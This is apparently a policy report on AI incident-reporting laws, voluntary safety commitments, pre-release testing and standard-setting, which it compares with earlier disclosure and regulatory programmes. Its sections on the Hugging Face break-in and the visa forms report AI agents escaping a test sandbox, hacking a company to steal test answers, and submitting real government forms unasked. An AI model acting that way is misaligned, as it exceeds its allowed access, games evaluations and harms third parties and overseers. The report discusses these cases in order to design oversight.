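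The evidence from drinking water is stronger. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations, and those serving 10,000 people or more have had to mail it. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) compared suppliers that had to mail reports with those that did not, using data on 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Mailing cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Large suppliers differ from small ones in other ways, but the study covers both groups before and after the rule began.

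There is no longer good evidence that restaurant hygiene grades, the best-known success of disclosure, kept people out of hospital. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grades in their windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California and found a 20 percent drop in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness there was bound to fall afterwards. The same method also produced an equal "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Inspectors may still have found cleaner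 kitchens after grading began.

Laws that make companies tell people when their personal data is stolen have had a modest effect on identity theft. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. They used consumer complaints from 2002 to 2009 and relied on American states having adopted the laws at different times.

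Disclosure can also do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for heart bypass surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere. Surgeons and hospitals shifted operations towards healthier people, which protected their scores, and sicker patients ended up with worse health and higher costs. The published rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but doctors could see risks that the adjustment missed.

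Water reports and breach notices both contain facts that the organisation can't easily redefine, such as the violation of a fixed legal limit or the theft of a named person's records. Both also go directly to people with a reason to care, who can complain to the town council or cancel a bank card. The surgeons, by contrast, could improve their numbers by changing which patients they treated.

The state AI laws share few of these strengths. Developers write their own frameworks, so a customer can't easily compare two of them, and the incident reports go to a state office that keeps them confidential. Developers can also do what the surgeons did and improve their record by avoiding the cases that make it look bad. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a duty to report, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company gains by testing less. A drafter who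 wants accurate incident counts therefore also has to require a minimum amount of testing and monitoring.

### The Hugging Face break-in under the existing rules

The break-in is a good test of the laws because officials would clearly want to hear about such an incident. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and placed the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

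SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways, and New York and Illinois use the same wording. Three of them require harm that has already happened:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion, so none of these applies.

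That leaves deception, which counts only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and does so in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena examine each condition. The models got round OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every means available to finish the task, and it wasn't clear that they had tried to hide anything. The test was meant to measure hacking inside the sandbox, not an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably doesn't cover the event. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because stealing test answers falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

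Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials concluded the event fell below the threshold. Fischer and Presta found no breakout that had clearly met the threshold by the end of November. Under the definition, a company must decide whether a model deceived it, and how much the danger has grown, before it has any duty to report. But those are the questions officials want incident reports to help answer.

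The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. None of these clearly describes the theft of test answers. The Act also excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market, so a developer could also argue that an incident at that stage isn't covered. The Commission has said that serious cybersecurity breaches count, but Fischer and Presta note that its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for a first report on such a breach.

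OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cautions that this doesn't show the European law is much better, since it is unclear whether the law required the report. The size of the possible fine may have mattered more than the definition. A company unsure of its duty has much more reason to report when the maximum fine is 3 percent of its worldwide turnover than when it is $1 million. The Commission's reporting template also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which gives companies one less reason not to report.

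### Wording that would have caught it

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 it proposed a change of its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description matches the Hugging Face incident almost exactly, but it may be too narrow to cover future incidents.

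An episode at Anthropic shows why. The company told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 visa applications there across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the matter itself in October. The form was open to the public, so the model did not bypass any security or expose any secrets.

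The following clause would cover both events: *A developer must report any event, in training, testing, internal use or after release, in which a model enters a computer system without permission, or takes a significant action outside the developer's own systems that nobody instructed, whether or not harm results.* It relies on facts that a company can establish from its records and leaves out the model's motives. The table applies each wording to the break-in, the visa forms and the false police tip.

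| Wording | Hugging Face | Visa forms | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No, according to California | No | No |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes | No | No |
| Federal guidance of October 2026 (voluntary) | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Clause above | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The federal guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA uses the term "super intelligence control incident". Hoefer explains that an event counts if an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no one outside the company is harmed. The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

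A wide definition could leave officials with too many trivial reports. The evidence so far suggests the number would be manageable, since Anthropic found only four break-ins when it searched its own test records. Near misses would add many more, but companies could report those in batches every few months. The word "significant" would also take time to interpret. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

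Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency refine the definition through regulations. That is quicker than amending the law after every unforeseen incident, but it gives officials more discretion and companies less certainty. The law can reduce the uncertainty by naming two or three events that always count, such as any unauthorised entry into another organisation's system, and letting the agency decide what else does.

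Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have come closer to covering the break-in, because it included cases where a model acted without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls. But it also required proof that the event had increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument.

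### The federal demand of October 2026

In response to the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, announced on October 9, 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

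Officials can't create a fine by announcement; they would need a statute that already allows one or a new act of Congress. They can pressure developers in other ways, as the June export order showed, so the large companies will probably comply for now. But the duty is vague and the threats behind it are unstated. A company can't tell what counts as an incident or when "immediately" begins, and a later administration could drop the demand without a vote. Developers that need nothing from Washington have the least reason to obey.

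Within days, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, and the three agencies published their guidance the next day. The agencies' practices are voluntary, but the task force says that reporting is compulsory. Congress could resolve the contradiction by putting the agencies' definition into a statute with a deadline and a penalty. California's Office of Emergency Services can already designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's if it is at least as strict, so a developer could satisfy both by following the federal rule.

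Hoefer also warns that plaintiffs and prosecutors could use a frank report, because it sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time. Some reformers would offer limited immunity in return for early reports, though this would disadvantage people injured by a model.

### The free-speech objection

Companies can argue that requiring them to publish safety documents forces them to speak, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts. xAI made this argument in December 2025 when it sued over AB 2013, a separate California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. American courts tend to accept rules that require businesses to state plain facts about their products. The Supreme Court set that approach in *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement, for information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". Courts are much more hostile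 to laws that make a company give an opinion on a disputed subject.

Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show how a disclosure rule can be blocked as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism, because those reports would reveal opinions on contested questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online services assess how their designs might expose children to harmful material. The court treated those assessments as compelled speech even though the state had said it would keep them confidential. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it give its views on "catastrophic risk", an idea that experts dispute, and that confidential filing doesn't solve the problem.

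Defenders of the laws have a good answer. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because it makes companies disclose how they assess risks and lets the public judge, without telling developers what their models should say. The social media cases concerned lawful speech that the state disliked, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This answer is weaker when the risk assessment covers what a model tells its users, such as instructions for making a pathogen, because a court might see the disclosure requirement as a rule about speech.

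The rule's wording can also lower this risk. A duty to report that a model entered another company's system on a certain date requires a fact, as do many of the reports banks and airlines make to their regulators every day, while a duty to explain how the company thinks about catastrophe requires something closer to an opinion. A drafter can build the rule mainly on the factual duties and put the framework in a separate part, with a clause that keeps the rest in force if a court strikes that part down.

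## Securing voluntary commitments and testing before release

Under disclosure rules, officials mostly learn what a developer has already done. To examine a model before release, they need either the developer's consent or a statute compelling access, which Congress has not passed. Since 2023 the US government has therefore relied on promises from the companies, and the main difficulty has been getting them to keep those promises when doing so hurts their business.

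### What makes a promise hold

Developers have their own reasons for signing voluntary commitments. A source told Axios that the White House's testing programme depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* suggests that leading firms also gain from helping to write the rules, because they can present themselves as the responsible ones and keep smaller competitors out. Either motive can lead a company to sign, but neither gives it much reason to delay a profitable model a year later.

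A company that expects Congress to require testing may keep a milder voluntary commitment to show that no law is needed. The threat of such a law grew in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, counts 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, and predicts subpoenas and hearings on how developers test their models. But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so until January 2029 a testing law needs either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Companies therefore have more reason to fear an investigation than a statute.

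Outsiders must also be able to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, because it faces no consequences for a breach that nobody notices. Commitments therefore have to be as precise as enforceable rules.

The law can punish companies for breaking some voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. A developer that advertises outside testing and skips it could fall under this rule. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had misled users about privacy, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement. The penalty was about 9 percent of its revenue in the previous year, three times the share that the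 EU can fine a model developer, but it came seven years after the order.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry may end without charges, but it still makes careless promises riskier. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that they match what the company tells regulators. Companies that follow this advice could make more honest promises, or just vaguer ones.

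Deception law protects customers, so it gives the FTC little power over terms that a developer agrees to privately with the White House and that customers never see.

### From published pledges to testing agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These included having their models tested before release, protecting unreleased weights and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The government took on no duty to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

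In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero on securing its model weights may still have protected them well but said little about it. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether signing changed companies' behaviour. It does show that, two years on, the public could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised.

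Testing agreements give officials direct access to the models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let NIST examine major new models before and after release. CAISI, its testing centre, signed further agreements with developers in 2026, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. (The administration has since renamed it CAISSI, to fit the term "super intelligence".)

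The agreements have produced at least one clear result. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a known trick for manipulating the model, the flaws let an attacker take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is one case, reported by a company with an interest in looking cooperative, but the flaws were real and OpenAI's own staff had missed them.

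It was also an easy case, because OpenAI wanted the flaws fixed as much as the testers did. Such an agreement doesn't help officials when they think a model is too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements left out some frontier companies and did not make the results public.

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

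The executive order of June 2026 added the intelligence agencies to this arrangement. It works in stages:

1. The NSA runs its classified hacking tests, and its director decides whether the result makes the model a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can repair their defences.

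Developers can decline the later stages, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). They may never learn the result, because the order directs officials to share assessments "as appropriate".

The 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, not when it goes on public sale. Just Security notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the early-access stage can last. A model could in principle stay in early access indefinitely. The order also directs the NSA to measure only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a pathogen could escape designation.

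An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, secured the shorter period and helped keep the programme voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The length of the period affects the government's workload as well as the companies' sales. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a count of six model releases in one three-month span. At 30 days each, examiners would have had an average of two models to examine at any time, compared with six at 90 days each.

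Officials had until August 1 to write the detailed framework. A White House official said they finished it on time, The Next Web reported, but the administration would not publish it. On August 4, companies came to Washington to review what Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described as the current draft. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials met the deadline in any useful sense or which models the framework covers.

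According to Axios, the administration has disclosed that the framework places no restrictions on open models after their release. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their makers have no reason to seek Washington's approval, so strong models can still be released without going through the programme.

Over the summer, OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before its release, and Google did the same with a model built for cybersecurity. Both did so before August, so the framework can't explain their cooperation. A more likely cause is the Commerce Department's June export order against Anthropic, which the company escaped only after making commitments of its own.

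### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, covers a wider range of dangers. According to Mascellino, its signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. A committee of independent directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that problems are fixed.

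Large companies already organise their financial controls in layers like these. In both cases, a problem that one layer misses or hides may reach the board through another. But every layer belongs to the company or works under contract to it. The findings go to the board, and the accord gives the government no right to see them. The arrangement also falls well short of a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that can punish its members.

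Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies had accepted responsibility. The text mentions that laws or regulations may follow, so some threat remains.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a timetable. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

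These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were. Anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has named its auditor. Later failures will be harder to spot. Warning signs would include a company that won't disclose the scope of its audit, an auditor that also sells the company other services, or a year of audits that report no serious problems.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which negotiated the dates. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends around February 12, 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models. It warned developers that late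 notification of incidents "will not be tolerated", but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### The bills that would compel testing

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals for compulsory oversight, compared in the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

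The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

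Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. The new Democratic majorities can bring them to a vote, but they would still need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

The instruments differ most in what happens when a test goes badly.

| Instrument | Status | What officials can do if a model fails |
|---|---|---|
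| White House commitments (2023) | Published promise | Nothing directly; the FTC can act if the promise deceived customers |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | Tell the developer and suggest a fix |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access | Nothing under the order itself; they would need another power, such as export controls |
| September accord | "Morally binding" | Nothing; the company's own board oversees the repair |
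| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Block a dangerous model, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Refuse approval, which stops the release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Block the model or limit the growth of capabilities; the developer is also liable for unintended actions against third parties |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed compulsory testing, but they disagree on whether the government should be able to stop a release. Khan (2026) compares their plans in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the plan OpenAI published in June 2026, CAISI would evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's plan from the same month would let the government block a model that failed, or reverse its release.

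How a rule treats agency delay matters as much as whether the agency can block a release. An understaffed agency lets every model through if its silence counts as consent, and stops every model if silence counts as refusal, including models that would have helped people defend themselves. Khan concludes that the OpenAI plan would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

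### What earlier voluntary programmes achieved

The chemical industry tried something like the accord after the Bhopal disaster. In 1989 its American trade association made members adopt Responsible Care, a code covering pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours. In the code's first decade, the association expelled no members for breaking it and required no outside checks.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using Toxics Release Inventory data. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Dirtier firms were also more likely to join, which fits the suspicion that some cared more about the reputation membership gave them than about reducing pollution. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger matched members'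 plants with similar non-member plants and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents, which Responsible Care cut by about 69 percent at members' plants. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. Voluntary codes may therefore work best where a company already loses from the harm and needs help to prevent it. Theft of model weights is that kind of harm for an AI developer. If its model helps a stranger attack a hospital, however, other people bear most of the harm, as they do with pollution.

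The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme appeared to get better results. In 1991 the agency asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels, by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and industry reached the 50 percent goal a year early. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon studied 123 chemical firms in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999). After accounting for firms choosing whether to join, they estimated that the programme reduced releases by about 28 percent between 1991 and 1993. Firms were more likely to take part if they faced stricter air pollution rules or liability for contaminated land, which supports the idea that the threat of law gives companies a reason to keep voluntary commitments.

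Later work weakened the finding. Some of the reductions were in ozone-depleting chemicals that the Clean Air Act was already forcing companies to phase out. Gamper-Rabindran left those chemicals out and found that participating chemical plants had not cut their emissions. In a 2007 paper with Martina Vidovic, Khanna herself concluded that much of the decline continued a trend that began before the programme.

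Even so, 33/50 had features that the accord lacks. It set a numerical target, a baseline year and a final date, and the Toxics Release Inventory showed each participant's progress. AI developers have no equivalent measure, and until they do, a company can hire an auditor on time without becoming any safer.

### What compulsory approval costs

Congress once faced almost the same choice about drugs that now divides OpenAI and Anthropic. Under a 1938 law, a company sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe and could normally start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data on a sedative called thalidomide, and each request restarted the 60-day wait. Meanwhile, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a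 drug works and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the change had done more harm than good. The number of genuinely new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. He found little sign that the later drugs were better, so he concluded that patients had lost useful medicines and gained almost nothing.

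The cause of the fall in new drugs is disputed. The fall began before 1962, and other countries saw one too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. Something common to both countries therefore explains a large part of the American drop, and the American law probably explains much of the rest.

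Later evidence gives less support to Peltzman's view of the benefits. The FDA reviewed the drugs that companies introduced between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, nearly a third. Patients had been paying for those drugs and perhaps going without better ones.

Much of the cost of developing a medicine comes from proving that it works, which takes years of trials in patients. The AI bills address danger, and buyers can judge for themselves whether a model is useful. A 30-day danger test is closer to the 1938 system than to the 1962 one, so Peltzman's figures probably overstate what it would cost. They better indicate what could happen if the tests had no agreed method and no deadline, because officials who fear blame for a disaster can always ask for one more study.

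Approval also depends on who examines the product. The US aviation regulator has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, because it could never hire enough engineers to do it all. Boeing's staff did so for the 737 MAX, an airliner with new software that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

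A US House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when the software misfired in a 2012 simulator test, and had called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees acting for the regulator knew about the test, but none of them told the regulator. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of such employees who replied had perceived undue pressure.

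Regulators had delegated safety checks to manufacturers for decades while American flying grew far safer, so the practice isn't hopeless. It went wrong because people whose employer needed the aircraft on sale controlled what the regulator learned. An AI agency with few testers will face the same temptation to rely on a developer's own results. The SAFE AI Act draft would instead send government staff into the company. Those staff would still need the right to see raw test records, and employees would need a way to contact them without going through management.

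### Coercion without procedure

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the current programme is voluntary only in name. It bases this on the order of events. The export order against Anthropic came only ten days after Trump had ruled out compulsory licensing. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". The model became generally available on July 9, after Axios reported that the administration had approved it.

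OpenAI agreed to the request, so there was no order for it to challenge in court, and the government did not have to publish reasons, apply a known standard or decide by a set date. Just Security argues that the courts would have stopped the president from imposing a licensing system without a statute, but that a request companies are afraid to refuse can achieve much the same without court review. The danger is greatest where officials have favourites, because they could hold back one developer's model while a competitor's went on sale, and nobody outside could prove favouritism.

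Defenders reply that the voluntary approach is the only one that moves as fast as the technology. The government was reviewing GPT-5.6 within four weeks of the executive order, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing when Trump had shelved the order, argued that having no settled process would be worse, because officials would still get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and would overreact when a serious attack came.

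Events have supported only part of this argument. Trump signed the order, but the case-by-case interventions continued. By mid-June, Axios was describing a "shadow AI policy" (*Trump's shadow AI policy*, 2026) that shaped the industry without explicit rules. A process doesn't replace back channels if companies can't understand how it works.

Reviews can also be fast without being secret. Officials have good reason to classify the NSA's hacking tests, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. That reason doesn't apply to the timetable, the list of who decides or the grounds for asking a company to delay a release. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screening rule, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review.

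Without waiting for Congress, the president could also publish the framework and commit the government to let a release go ahead after 30 days unless officials invoke a named legal power and give the company written reasons. That would give the developer something to contest in court without taking any of the examiners' time.

A statute that let officials block a model would need stronger protections, partly because a developer would argue that having to ask permission to publish violates its freedom of speech. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board to decide quickly and, if it wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove its case.

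## Setting standards and choosing who writes them

By December 31, 2026, each company that signed the White House accord should have hired an outside auditor. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules. Frontier AI has no equivalent rules, so the companies and their auditors will largely decide between themselves what counts as a pass.

A technical standard is a written set of requirements, or a test method, that many organisations agree to use. It might specify how thick a boiler's steel plates must be or how a bank encrypts its messages. Standards cost governments little because industry experts, paid by their employers, do much of the writing. This gives those employers influence over the text, so a government should choose carefully whom it asks to write a standard.

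### How a voluntary document gains force

Nearly all standards start as voluntary. A legislature can make one compulsory by naming it in a law, as American states did with the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Since 1996, US federal agencies have had to use privately written standards where practical instead of writing their own. This saves officials work, but a law usually refers to one edition of a standard, so the law can fall behind when the private body publishes a new one.

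The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that supports a particular law. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard". Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. Other companies can comply in their own way, but they have to prove it themselves.

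Private parties can also help enforce standards. American fire insurers paid for much of the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical goods in 1894, because they had to pay for the fires that bad wiring caused. Buyers, including governments, can write a standard into their contracts.

Courts can also look to standards in negligence cases, but following common practice doesn't always protect a defendant. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, although most of the industry didn't supply them either. Texas's 2025 AI law gives companies more certainty by offering a defence to those that substantially follow the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

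### Four kinds of author

For standards, a government can rely on its own institute, an international or European committee, an industry body or licensed private auditors. Auditors mostly apply standards, but where the text is vague they also decide what it means in practice.

| Author | Who pays | Who decides | Speed | Usual form of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers, through an existing budget | Staff, after consulting outsiders | Five months for incident guidance; almost five years for an encryption standard | Pressure from other agencies or the president |
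| International or European committee | Employers of the experts; buyers of the documents | National standards bodies, by vote | Almost three and a half years for the first AI Act standard | Big companies can afford to send the most experts |
| Industry body | Its members | A board or members' experts | Three to four years for the boiler code | Leading members write rules that hurt rivals |
| Private auditors | Usually the company under audit | The auditor, within rules that others set | Weeks or months per audit | Auditors fear losing the client |

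### NIST: fast guidance and a slow competition

On May 14, 2026, two NIST officials presented *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides still "sketching the problem space". NIST had also invited developers, incident responders, academics and critical infrastructure operators to a workshop on the subject. Five months later, it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing the federal guidance on incidents.

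NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, from technical controls to public reporting. Under these practices, developers should give an AI agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and be able to stop it quickly. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), the document is the most detailed federal guidance on securing the environments in which developers test models.

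The agencies could work quickly because they built on existing cybersecurity guidance and didn't need competing companies to vote. They also left hard questions open. An auditor can check whether a company has an approved list of connections, but would struggle to check for "good engineering practices," which could mean almost anything. Companies are to write their own severity scores, so two companies could rate the same escape differently. The agencies list a common scoring system as future work.

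NIST's best-known success, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), took much longer. In 1997 NIST began looking for a cipher, a method of scrambling data, to replace an ageing government standard whose key was so short that in 1998 a campaign group built a machine that cracked it in under three days. NIST accepted 15 candidates from around the world, published them all and invited anyone to attack them, so rival designers had reason to look for flaws in each other's work. It narrowed the field to five in 1999, chose a design by two Belgians in 2000, and issued it as the new standard in 2001. Entrants had to agree that anyone could use the winning design without paying royalties.

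A study that NIST commissioned in 2018 estimated the economic benefit of AES at about $250 billion over 20 years. The study surveyed organisations that make or use encryption, extrapolated the results to the whole economy, and relied on guesses about what those organisations would have done without AES. Even if the true benefit were much smaller, it would still far exceed the cost of the competition that chose AES. The strongest evidence that the competition was rigorous is that after 25 years nobody has published a practical way to break the full cipher.

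NIST's independence has failed at least once. In 2006 it approved a method of generating random numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. Cryptographers soon pointed out that the design could hide a back door, and NIST advised against using the method in 2013, after leaked documents strengthened that suspicion. The public could examine the method, but NIST had not run an open contest or made the NSA explain its design choices. NIST also works with the NSA on AI, where classified results will make outside criticism harder.

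### The European committee and the code that filled the gap

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, appeared only in October 2026. By then the EU had postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready. Companies send many of the experts who write the standards, and the delay gave the industry more time, whether or not anyone intended it.

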